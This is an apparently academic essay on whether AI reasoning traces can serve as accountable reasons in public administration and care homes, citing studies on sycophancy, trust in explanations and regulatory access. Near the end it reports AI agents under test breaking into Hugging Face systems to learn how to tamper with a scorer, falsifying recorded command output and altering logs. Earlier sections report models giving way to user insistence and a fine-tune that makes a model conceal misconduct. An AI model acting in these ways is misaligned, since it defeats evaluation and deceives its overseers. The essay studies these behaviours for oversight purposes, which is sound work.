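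Some administrative lawyers think that generated reasons can fulfil the duty if a person properly reviews them. They argue that the law requires a legal explanation, which connects the facts to the rule, rather than a causal one. Civil servants don't have to describe their brain activity, so on this view they shouldn't have to describe the computation inside a model either. An official who checks a draft and agrees with it makes its reasons her own, and the model only saves her time. These lawyers can still accept that a model's text doesn't fulfil the duty when no person is meaningfully involved.

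Under one proposal, a person and a machine would each draft a decision in the same case, and a senior official would choose the more convincing draft without knowing who or what wrote it. Pasquale and Malgieri report that the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a related test, under which courts could use AI-written rationales that were indistinguishable from those of expert human judges. Both tests share the weakness of Moor's test for robots. They measure how persuasive the reasons are, so the letter about the painkillers could pass either test.

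The comparison with a civil servant's brain also overlooks the difference between how the model multiplies numbers, which the resident doesn't need to know, and whether his age affected the decision. A lawyer would recognize his age as a possible ground for the decision, so asking whether it mattered is much more like asking whether an official was biased than asking how her neurons work.

#### The case against generated reasons

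Pasquale and Malgieri consider a benefits office where one program scores applications by how closely they resemble past successful ones, and a language model then writes an opinion to explain the score. They call such explanations "misleading post hoc constructs" because the language model had no part in the decision. Making the explanations more factually accurate wouldn't meet their objection, since the rationale would still be separate from the real basis for the result.

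This argument is convincing for the system they describe, but it applies less directly to a reasoning trace, because a trace can influence the answer. They also argue that a program that only predicts the next word can't reason from law to facts. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether the predicted words affected the verdict.

They would still let a scoring program quickly approve the most urgent and obvious claims, even without written reasons, because delay harms the people the benefits are for. But they would never let automation refuse a claim that has passed a low threshold of plausibility. The resident's authority could therefore use its model to approve night visits quickly but not to turn him down.

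Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, asks what happens when a person does sign. Nevada's employment department planned to have a Google AI service recommend rulings on disputed unemployment benefits, based on hearing transcripts and other evidence. A human referee would review each recommendation, and the department hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee could then issue 84 rulings in a seven-hour day instead of two or three.

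Review at that speed might miss errors that are hard to correct later. Pasquale relays a warning that Nevada's district courts can't substitute their own judgement for the referee's, so a factual mistake that a hurried referee approves could survive an appeal. He also mentions two US federal judges whose staff used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

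#### Thinking as part of the duty

Pasquale's deeper objection is that a legal decision should come from someone who has engaged with the case. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian dispute over a proposed development on land that First Nations women considered sacred. A statute required a government minister to consider people's representations about the site, but the minister relied on a summary. Justice Kiefel held that a summary was not enough, because the minister would be considering "someone else's view" of the representations.

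Under that standard, the official who refused the resident would have to know what the resident's doctor wrote and what the resident said about his nights. Reading the model's account of them wouldn't be enough. The case concerned one statute and a duty that the minister couldn't delegate, so it doesn't establish a rule for every benefits office. Pasquale doesn't expect a minister to read every page of a 700-page submission, and he would allow automated decisions in simple, low-stakes matters such as fishing licences.

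People can break this rule without a machine, since people wrote the minister's summary. An authority whose staff sign colleagues' drafts unread has the same problem. Pasquale replies that a clerk at least applies legal reasoning to a world she has experienced, whereas a model can only simulate appreciating what a refusal means to someone. This may not be decisive for those who care mainly about whether reasons are accurate and contestable. But Pasquale holds that even a perfectly faithful trace wouldn't replace a person's attention.

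Both sides want a person who understands the case and could reach a different result, but they disagree about how often a person given a fluent draft will do this. The defenders recognize that people tend to trust computer output too much. They suggest, among other things, planting occasional errors in the drafts and telling officials about the practice so that officials keep checking.

Pasquale is right that it is difficult to prove afterwards whether somebody thought about a case. The authority could get some evidence by planting errors in the drafts. If its officials caught 9 out of 10 planted recommendations that ignored a doctor's letter, the resident would have some reason to believe that the official who signed his refusal had read his file. But such a test wouldn't detect age bias, because each draft could look sound by itself. An official could read the resident's whole file, agree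 with every sentence about the painkillers, and never learn that the model would probably have written a different recommendation for a man of 60.

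## Whether a language model can answer for the reasons it gives

When an official signs a refusal, the resident can ask her to defend it and can argue with her answer. In the care home, nobody signed the decision to call the nurse. If the resident objects, he can type his objection into the system, and the language model will reply. Whether the model has then answered for the decision depends on what answering for a decision involves.

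### Answerability, blame and accountability

To be answerable is to be open to a demand for one's reasons and able to defend, revise or withdraw them. The philosopher Angela Smith, in *Deep Responsibility*, holds that someone is responsible for a thing if it would make sense to ask her to justify it. It makes no sense to ask a smoke alarm to justify going off, though we can ask what set it off. *Answerability Without Answers* (2014) describes T. M. Scanlon's view as perhaps the best-known example of this approach. It says that an answer has to give reasons that at least purport to justify, so bad reasons can still count as an answer.

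People often answer badly for their reasons, or not at all, so a language model doesn't have to answer better than a stubborn person does. In *How Can We Answer for Answerability?*, Tierney quotes Smith's condition that a person be "open, in principle, to demands for justification", and complains that defenders of such views are vague about how to hold anyone answerable successfully.

David Shoemaker separates answerability from attributability. On his account, people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. Attributability concerns what an action shows about someone, so a nurse's lateness may be attributable to his carelessness even if he has no reason to offer for it.

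Owing an answer also differs from being open to blame. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that someone who owes an answer may be able to show that she did nothing wrong, or that she had a good excuse for a fault. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

Accountability also requires an audience with power. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines it as a relation in which an actor must explain itself to a forum that can question it and pass judgement. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, illustrates this with Magna Carta, which let four of 25 elected barons bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, and let the barons use force if he refused. Kun considers the threat of force essential because the king could have ignored the complaint without it.

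So the resident would want whoever answered him to understand his objection, defend the reason or withdraw it, and treat the outcome as binding next time. If he also wanted accountability, they would have to face a consequence for a bad answer.

### Understanding the objection

If a patient writes that he and his doctor agreed he would rather be in pain than drowsy for his daughter's visit, a current model will probably address that point. When Henselmans and colleagues had models answer critical questions about their own moral arguments, the judges failed each model on relevance less than 0.5% of the time.

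It is more useful for the resident to know whether the reply depends on the content of his objection, or only on the fact that he objected, than whether the model understands anything. A relevant reply doesn't settle whether it understands. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the more useful question in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*. They pressed models to accept particular answers, sometimes adding a fallacious argument or an emotional appeal. Plain repetition persuaded models in 15.0% of conversations, fallacies in 12.9% and emotional appeals in 13.2%.

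Fallacies didn't help, which is encouraging. But repetition contains no argument, so the models that gave way to it were responding to insistence. The experiment included no good arguments for the answers being pushed, so it doesn't show whether models would have given good arguments more weight.

### Defending a reason or giving it up

Yang and colleagues tested eight models from eight developers on 200 questions, with reasoning switched off. After the model's first answer, the user pushed a particular answer three times. Where a question had a right answer, the user pushed a wrong one. The table gives the share of conversations that ended with the model endorsing the user's answer, excluding those where the model had endorsed it before any pressure.

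| What the user pushed | Model endorsed it at the end |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer about an established fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that takes 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy question | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

On the harder puzzles, most of the models that accepted the user's wrong answer couldn't solve the puzzle themselves. Models accepted the wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve, but in only 3.5% of those about puzzles they could solve reliably. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted no wrong answers on any puzzle or equation.

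These results are much better than some earlier ones. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models went along with false medical information up to 100% of the time. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, no model exceeded 5.8% on clinical questions with a single right answer, though the two studies used different methods.

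The resident's case has no answer key, and it looks most like the last row of the table. If he keeps insisting that he should wait for his medicine, many models would probably adopt his view. With maximum reasoning, Sonnet 5's endorsement of personal choices fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, but Luna's stayed at about 90%. A high figure isn't necessarily a fault, because endorsing someone's choice about his own life can be a proper way to respect it. But a model is at fault if it said it was calling the nurse because the pain would be serious, then drops that reason without learning anything new about the pain. The experiment used no standing instructions, so a model given the care home's written policy might be firmer.

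#### When a challenge helps

Someone who answers for a reason should withdraw it if it is wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026), which concerns short factual answers, reports that challenges with no argument behind them, such as "Are you sure?", lead models to abandon correct answers without fixing wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) is more favourable, finding that self-correction outweighs caving in when models have room to finish reasoning. When they don't, the two behave like results of a single tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one suppresses the other. This dependence on room to reason may explain why the papers disagree.

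*Room to Reconsider* recommends checking whether pushback breaks even before calling it harmful. If a model is right at first with probability *p*, abandons right answers at rate *a* and corrects wrong ones at rate *b*, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*b* − *pa*

Suppose that, when challenged, a model abandons 10% of its right answers (*a*) and corrects 30% of its wrong ones (*b*). If it starts out right 80% of the time, it loses 2 percentage points of accuracy, and if it starts out right 70% of the time, it gains 2. So whether willingness to reconsider makes a model more accurate depends partly on how accurate it was to begin with.

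#### Hedging

In Henselmans and colleagues' test, 18.2% of the scored defences failed at least one criterion, with rates ranging from 1.0% for GPT-5.4 to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Llama 3.3's rate was 50.6%, partly because it often ignored the required answer format. Sonnet 4.6 was one of the two judges, but the other, GPT-5.4, found Sonnet's whole defences insufficient at nearly the same rate.

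Models contradicted themselves or abandoned an argument outright in only 2.1% of the scored defences. They more often weakened the argument with words such as "might" and "perhaps". Explicit concessions were also rare, and 96.7% of the defences contained no phrase like "you're right" or "on reflection". A care system that argued this way might begin with "severe pain is serious harm" and end with "severe pain could arguably be serious for some residents". The resident would then have no firm claim to challenge, and could not rely on the system having withdrawn its original one.

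Some of that hedging may have been justified. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't separate a fair qualification from an evasive one, and that conceding a point is legitimate when a real person can accept the concession. Their models answered a list of questions, with no person there to accept a concession, whereas the users in Yang and colleagues' experiment wanted a particular answer. Models may hedge when questioned and give in when a user insists, and the resident needs a model that does neither.

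### Whether the model is defending the same reasons

People can usually remember something of how they made an earlier decision, but models often can't see their previous reasoning traces. Henselmans and colleagues therefore had to paste each model's trace back into the conversation before asking about it. This gave the models more information than they had when defending only the justification, which may partly explain why they defended their reasoning better.

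A model that explains the call to the nurse without access to the earlier trace is like a colleague who reads the file and works out why someone might have called. Even when the software returns the trace to the model, as Anthropic's does, the model may not use it.

Arguments from rules seem especially likely to change between a model's reasoning and its justification. When the reasoning relied on an established rule, the justification used the same kind of argument only 50.0% of the time, compared with 80.9% when the reasoning weighed actions against values. The sample of rule-based arguments was small, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Still, the result suggests that a care system could reach a decision by citing the home's policy and then defend it by describing the good consequences of a nurse's visit. The resident might then refute the argument about consequences without addressing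 the one about policy.

### Being bound next time

Suppose the model concedes that his agreement with his doctor should have settled the matter. The next night, it starts with the same weights, so the concession has no effect unless the home's software has stored it. GenEth could add a disputed case to its examples and learn a different principle, but a language model doesn't ordinarily learn from a conversation in this way. Baum and colleagues note that a manager can correct a human subordinate's misunderstanding by talking to him, but that conversation isn't guaranteed to change an AI agent's underlying dispositions.

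A model may abandon a concession within the same conversation. In some of Yang and colleagues' conversations, the user's mood changed while the choice they wanted endorsed stayed the same. When GPT-5.6 Luna had conceded in one of these conversations, it no longer endorsed the choice by the end in 56.5% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 55.9%. Some of these reversals may have been sensible, since a user's despair might be a good reason to stop encouraging a risky choice, but they still make it hard to treat a model's concession as a commitment.

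#### Who can change the reasons

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, tested how easily people can change a model's reasons. They took rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, many originally from Reddit, and had GPT-5 mini write self-interested opposites. They then fine-tuned three small open models, training one version of each on the original rules and one on the opposites. They tested each version on 100 dilemmas about keeping or revealing a secret, with no system prompt, with one that encouraged honesty and fairness, and with one that encouraged the reverse.

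Two of the researchers read a sample of the rationales without knowing which version had written them. For LLaMA-3.2-11B, the results were:

| Version and prompt | Main kind of reason given |
|---|---|
| Original model, no prompt | Safety rules 40%, moral principles 40% |
| Trained on the opposites, no prompt | Self-interest 85% |
| Trained on the opposites, honesty prompt | Moral principles 100% |
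| Original model, reverse prompt | Self-interest 85% |

In one dilemma, executives had interfered in an investigation. The original model disclosed the interference for the sake of transparency, while the version trained on the opposites reported that the investigation had found no problems, to avoid damaging the company's reputation.

The sample covered 180 rationales in nine conditions, or 20 in each, so 85% means 17 rationales. Qwen-3.5-9B changed less, and about 70% of its reasons were still moral ones after the same training. The paper is also unclear about which choice was meant to be harmful, since it presents concealment as the safe option in its design and as misconduct in its results. This doesn't affect the main finding about reasons, that one paragraph of instructions could replace those that training had instilled.

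A system's ability to defend a reason doesn't guarantee that the reason is good. If the care home's manager edits the prompt tonight, the system may defend tomorrow's calls on principles it didn't use today, probably fluently. In a larger test, 63.4% of the answers from the LLaMA version trained on the opposites were wrong by the original rules but internally consistent. Nguyen and colleagues observe that people find a coherent defence of bad conduct harder to contest than a muddled one.

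### Facing a consequence

People can retrain a model, restrict it or switch it off. These actions are sanctions only if the model has something to lose, which nobody has established. Kun's view of sanctions as tools for steering future behaviour partly avoids this question. If retraining makes the system stop discounting old people's refusals, residents get the protection that accountability was meant to provide, whether or not the model suffers.

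But a sanction also makes people respond. The king had to answer the barons because they could raise an army. A model will reply to the resident in any case, but it can't retrain itself, and the companies and managers who can retrain it may ignore the resident. A fine or the loss of a licence would give them a reason to pay attention.

### Can the model answer in a thin sense?

One position is that a model can be answerable without being conscious. The Andersons distinguished justifying an act from being morally responsible for it, so a machine might only need to respond to objections in the right way. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes philosophers who think a sufficiently complex system could have the capacities that moral agency requires, and others who reply that AI systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. It argues that both sides are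 wrong to focus on the system's own properties, because people confer standing in a moral practice by keeping track of who is committed to what.

Within one conversation, a good model comes fairly close to thin answerability. It can address the resident's point, defend a checkable claim and sometimes correct a mistake. If the home recorded what the system told residents and its staff enforced it, the model's words could even count as commitments, but the enforcement would come from the staff. Calling the model answerable would be misleading if it led the resident to expect that winning the argument would change what happens tomorrow.

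### Only people and firms?

Another position treats the model as an instrument. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that we can judge language models' outputs by moral standards but that the models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. On this view, the nurse can call the trace a poor argument, as she could an anonymous leaflet, without holding the model responsible for it.

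Nguyen and colleagues similarly treat the model as a "proxy actor". Its rationales serve as an account that auditors can trace to training data and prompts, and the people behind those remain responsible. They recognize that rationales may be unfaithful, but answer that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, not hidden internal processes. Their comparison leaves out that a forum can punish an official for a false explanation, which gives her a reason to tell the truth. A model's explanation lacks that assurance, so a forum needs some other check on it.

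People who use a model may also be unable to answer well. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a public employee who ranks job applicants with software. She honestly explains that the software seemed the fairest and most accurate method available in the time she had. Because she was poorly trained, she doesn't know that it is unsuitable for these applicants. Loi and Spielkamp conclude that no reasonable person should accept her reasons as satisfactory, and that blaming her wouldn't fix this. Her managers pushed her to use the software, yet an applicant may be entitled to an explanation only from her department.

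#### The responsibility gap

This leads to the worry that nobody can answer for the judgement that this man's pain was serious. The care home didn't form it, and the model that produced it can't be held to it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Suppose the nurse came and gave the resident his painkiller, and he then slept through his daughter's visit. Suppose too that the home had written a careful policy and nobody could have foreseen this. On Shoemaker's account, people are answerable only if they had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, so the home seems to have nothing to answer for. Baum and colleagues adopt their co-author Maximilian Kiener's reply that the home had an earlier opportunity, when it could take precautions against this type of harm. Because its role obliged it to guard against such harm, it owes an answer even if its precautions were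 faultless. They call this strict answerability, by analogy with legal offences that don't require fault.

The developer may owe an answer too, for instance if its model failed to apply a sound policy. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that one party's responsibility reduces another's, so the home can't excuse itself by pointing to the developer. Their account covers only a single person supervising a system, and they say that extending it to institutions needs more work. A care home has owners, managers and night staff, any of whom might tell the resident to ask someone else.

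Strict answerability settles who owes the resident an answer, but it doesn't explain why the system called. Baum and colleagues hold that people are still entitled to an answer when nobody can reconstruct what the system weighed, but an honest answer might then have to include "we don't know why it called".

### Can the care home adopt the trace as its own reason?

The morning after the call, the manager reads the trace. It cites the doctor's warning and classes the expected pain as serious harm. She finds this convincing and wants to give it to the resident as the home's reason. She could tell him either of two things:

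- "We stand by the call because your doctor expected severe pain, and we consider that serious harm."
- "We called the nurse because your doctor expected severe pain."

To make the first statement true, she has to read the doctor's note, consider his agreement about his daughter's visit, and decide that she still agrees with the call. She is then responsible for defending the reason, and the resident can argue with someone who is able to change the policy.

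Nothing she decides can make the second statement true. If the system called because he was 91, that remains its reason whatever she thinks in the morning. The law of agency makes a similar distinction. When a business ratifies a contract that someone signed on its behalf without authority, the contract binds the business, but the person's reason for signing doesn't change.

Still, the home was involved before the call, because it had chosen the policy and given it to the system. If tests show that the calls depend on the severity of the pain and not the resident's age, the manager has good grounds for saying that the system applied the home's own rule, as she might say of a nurse who followed it. But nobody at the home judged that night that this man's pain was serious, and the manager can adopt that judgement only from the morning onwards.

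Without such tests, she would be in the position of Loi and Spielkamp's employee. If she routinely adopted whatever the system wrote, she would also commit the home to different grounds in different letters. A resident whose refusal was clear could then quote one letter against another.

She may also disagree with the trace and think the home should have left the resident alone, since he had settled the matter with his doctor. She can then tell him that the call was a mistake, apologize, and add an exception to the policy for prior choices. The model could have written the same apology, but the system would have followed the old policy again that night.

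## What users, affected people and regulators can do with a trace

The care home's manager could read the trace and decide whether to endorse it. Others want different things from it. A nurse called at night wants to know whether the system is right. A resident who loses something because of a decision has a claim to a justification he can dispute. A regulator wants evidence of how the system behaves. A trace that reveals a disgraceful reason may be better evidence of this than one that gives a good reason.

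### Users

A trace helps the nurse only if it makes her better at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones. If it only makes her believe the system more often, she will accept more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates eight science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them, each with an AI's answer. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different material with the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers each group accepted.

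| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Later explanation defending the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Later arguments for and against the answer | 67.7 | 46.9 |

The paper's abstract claims that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The figures give this some support for the one-sided explanation but none for the trace, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The researchers also calculated

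false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

This was 41.9% with the trace and 47.3% with the answer alone, so the trace helped a little even by their own measure. With groups this small, differences of a few points could be chance. But people who had read a full trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

People's sense of whether a trace had helped them was misleading. When they rated a trace as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

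#### When readers can check the reasoning

Reasoning seems to help more when readers can check it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

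In another of the team's experiments, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, helped by an AI that got six out of ten right. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%. Those who also saw its written explanations scored 72.5%, which was better than the AI itself. They corrected 47.5% of its mistakes, compared with 27.5% for the answers-only group, but still left more than half uncorrected. A reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with the question, which is probably harder to do with an account of a visual pattern.

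Experts can benefit too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its usual short answer. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out the steps (80% of cases, compared with 75%). Among cases where the format made no difference to whether GPT-4 was right, the explanations had no significant effect, although this comparison excluded cases where GPT-4's help may have mattered most.

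A nurse might do even better with the evidence and no argument. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues ran fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind with an average of 72 people per condition. They focused on 280 sentences that the AI checker was least confident about. The table gives the percentage of people's ratings that were correct.

| Help from the AI | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
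|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, with its reasoning and verdict | 86 | Significantly worse than with no help |

The care system could do this by showing the nurse the doctor's note and the policy's sentence about serious harm before any argument. The benefit may not last, though. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

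#### Moral arguments with a missing step

The experiment closest to the nurse's situation involved moral judgements. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and a short scenario with an AI's reasoning and verdict. The researchers had put an error into most of the arguments. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the arguments with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound arguments.

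A missing step would be the most dangerous error in the care home. If the trace leaves out the resident's agreement with his doctor, every sentence in it can still be true, so the nurse has to notice the omission. Omissions may also be the most common error. Park and colleagues found them in roughly 56% to 68% of the untampered reasoning they examined from six models. An automated checker wouldn't easily solve the problem, because models prompted to look for omissions caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged half of the sound arguments.

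The more people agreed with the system's verdict, the more they trusted the system (a correlation of 0.82). People who missed an error trusted it about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Errors were harder to spot when the wording was confident (40.5% of participants reported one) than when it was cautious (50.4%). A nurse who already thinks the resident needs his painkiller may therefore read the trace least carefully.

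#### Liking a trace and using it

In several experiments, people's opinion of an explanation changed but their use of it didn't. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), people found clearer reasoning steps more useful but did not judge maths answers more accurately. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that linked each claim to its evidence moderately lowered trust in the model (by 0.44 standard deviations) but did not significantly change how much people relied on it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers and made people less likely to ask a follow-up question.

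Companies may have a reason to show users some reasoning whether or not it helps users catch mistakes. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot found it less warm and engaging when it showed no thinking.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons. They worry that text resembling human thought makes a model seem capable of expertise, and that users who also believe it knows more than they do will let its judgement replace their own. The experiments justify the worry but not the advice. Explanations helped people with the logic questions, and a nurse who gets no reasons has less to check. Lack and colleagues accept that a researcher can reasonably rely on a model's summaries of articles if she checks them against the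 originals. A nurse can similarly check a model's reasons against the resident's file.

### People who never used the model

The resident who was refused a night nurse by a public authority does not see the model's trace. A model read his file and an official sent him a letter, so he may not know that a model was involved. Under the EU's AI Act, an authority that uses a listed high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people will have to tell them so, but this rule applies only from December 2027.

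In the meantime, he can use the GDPR to ask whether the authority holds data about him and to get a copy. It is uncertain whether that copy has to include the trace. In 2014, the EU's highest court ruled that when Dutch officials wrote internal notes to work out whether to grant residence permits, the facts about the applicants were personal data but the legal analysis was not. In 2017, it ruled that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. Both rulings concerned the law before the GDPR, and a trace resembles both the notes and the comments. If a trace says "The applicant's doctor reports severe pain", that is clearly a fact about him. If it then says "So serious harm is unlikely", that could be an assessment of him or a piece of legal analysis. If the authority treats it as legal analysis, he could get the facts he already knew without the step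 he wants to dispute.

The trace may also no longer exist. The AI Act will require developers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but it defines logs as records of events and doesn't mention reasoning traces, so a log of the time, the file and the recommendation might be enough to comply. The GDPR also forbids organizations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. If the authority refused the resident in January and he first hears about the model in August, it may already have lawfully deleted the trace.

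Even an authority that kept everything might be unable to read the reasoning, because some developers return the original trace only in encrypted form. A summary may not be a safe substitute, since Henselmans and colleagues cite research by Panfilov and colleagues showing that summaries can misrepresent the reasoning. An authority could therefore store the encrypted text for years and still be unable to tell the resident what it says.

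If he gets a readable trace, it helps him most where it differs from the letter. The letter already tells him that the authority thinks his care home can give him painkillers at night, so he can dispute that without the trace. If the trace included a remark about his age that the official left out of the letter, he would have a new ground of appeal. But the trace is only evidence of what happened, and the authority still owes him reasons it is prepared to defend.

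### Regulators and investigators

Regulators can demand material that the resident can't. Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce requests for documents and information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine developers for misleading answers as well as for refusing to answer. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems and will be able to request their logs once the postponed rules apply.

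These powers don't mention reasoning traces either, though a request for information needed to check compliance could probably cover traces that a developer has kept. Oversight is also split between regulators. The Commission's powers are aimed at the developer, while the record of the resident's refusal may be on the computers of the authority that refused him. Illinois adopted an audit law in 2026, and any such law is more useful if auditors can read the traces rather than only the company's description of its procedures.

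A regulator can learn a lot without the original trace. Kun describes audit studies of discrimination, in which pairs of testers who are very similar except in one respect, such as ethnicity, deal with people such as landlords. Researchers record many of these encounters and look for differences in treatment. A regulator with access to the authority's model could do the same with files that differ only in age, and could check the new traces for any statement that older applicants are treated differently. The resident can't do this himself because he has only one file and one refusal.

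#### What METR learned from agents' reasoning

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then investigated the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' original reasoning traces. This is far more than OpenAI's customers get.

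The investigators used the traces to find out why agents had joined the attack. The most common stated reason was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or passwords and shared infrastructure. An outsider who saw only the break-in might have guessed that the agents were stealing answers. The traces also showed that much of the behaviour stemmed from a mistaken belief, drawn from a research paper, that the scorer would fail agents for obvious cheating.

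Stated reasons can be inaccurate, but these investigators could compare them with what the agents did and with the messages they sent one another. For example, agents that claimed to be studying the scorer had built tools to collect information about it. Someone reading a single trace about one resident has no similar evidence to check it against.

In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the recorded output of a command. The cases the investigators saw were tests and easy to notice. Agents also altered some logs they could reach, but the transcripts didn't come from those logs, and the investigators found no successful edits to the transcripts' source. An organization that wants to rely on its traces should therefore store them where the system can't change them.

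Greenblatt also reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That finding is weaker than the one about the scorer, because an agent with such a motive might have kept it out of its trace.

#### What the investigation left open

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, as reposted by beSpacific (2026), reports that three people worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. Nearly all the data came from one week, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. By agreement with OpenAI, the investigation left out many questions, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators state that, except where they noted otherwise,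 it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

METR didn't accept payment for the work, and Greenblatt thinks the access sets an excellent precedent. I agree, but OpenAI chose to grant it. Kun observes that a body holding someone to account often depends on that party's cooperation for detailed information. METR also depended on companies' cooperation for its first report on risks from AI agents inside companies. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to models' reasoning, and each could approve which non-public evidence METR used. The Decoder reports that METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. I think the law should require this for serious incidents, because a company has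 the most reason to refuse access when the traces would embarrass it.

METR's investigators used the traces as evidence, so they didn't need the agents' reasons to be good. A regulator could read the authority's traces in the same way, discover that the model discounts older applicants, and order the authority to stop using it. That would help the resident the next time he applied. But to find out whether he should have had a night nurse this winter, he would still need an official to look at his file again and give her own reasons.
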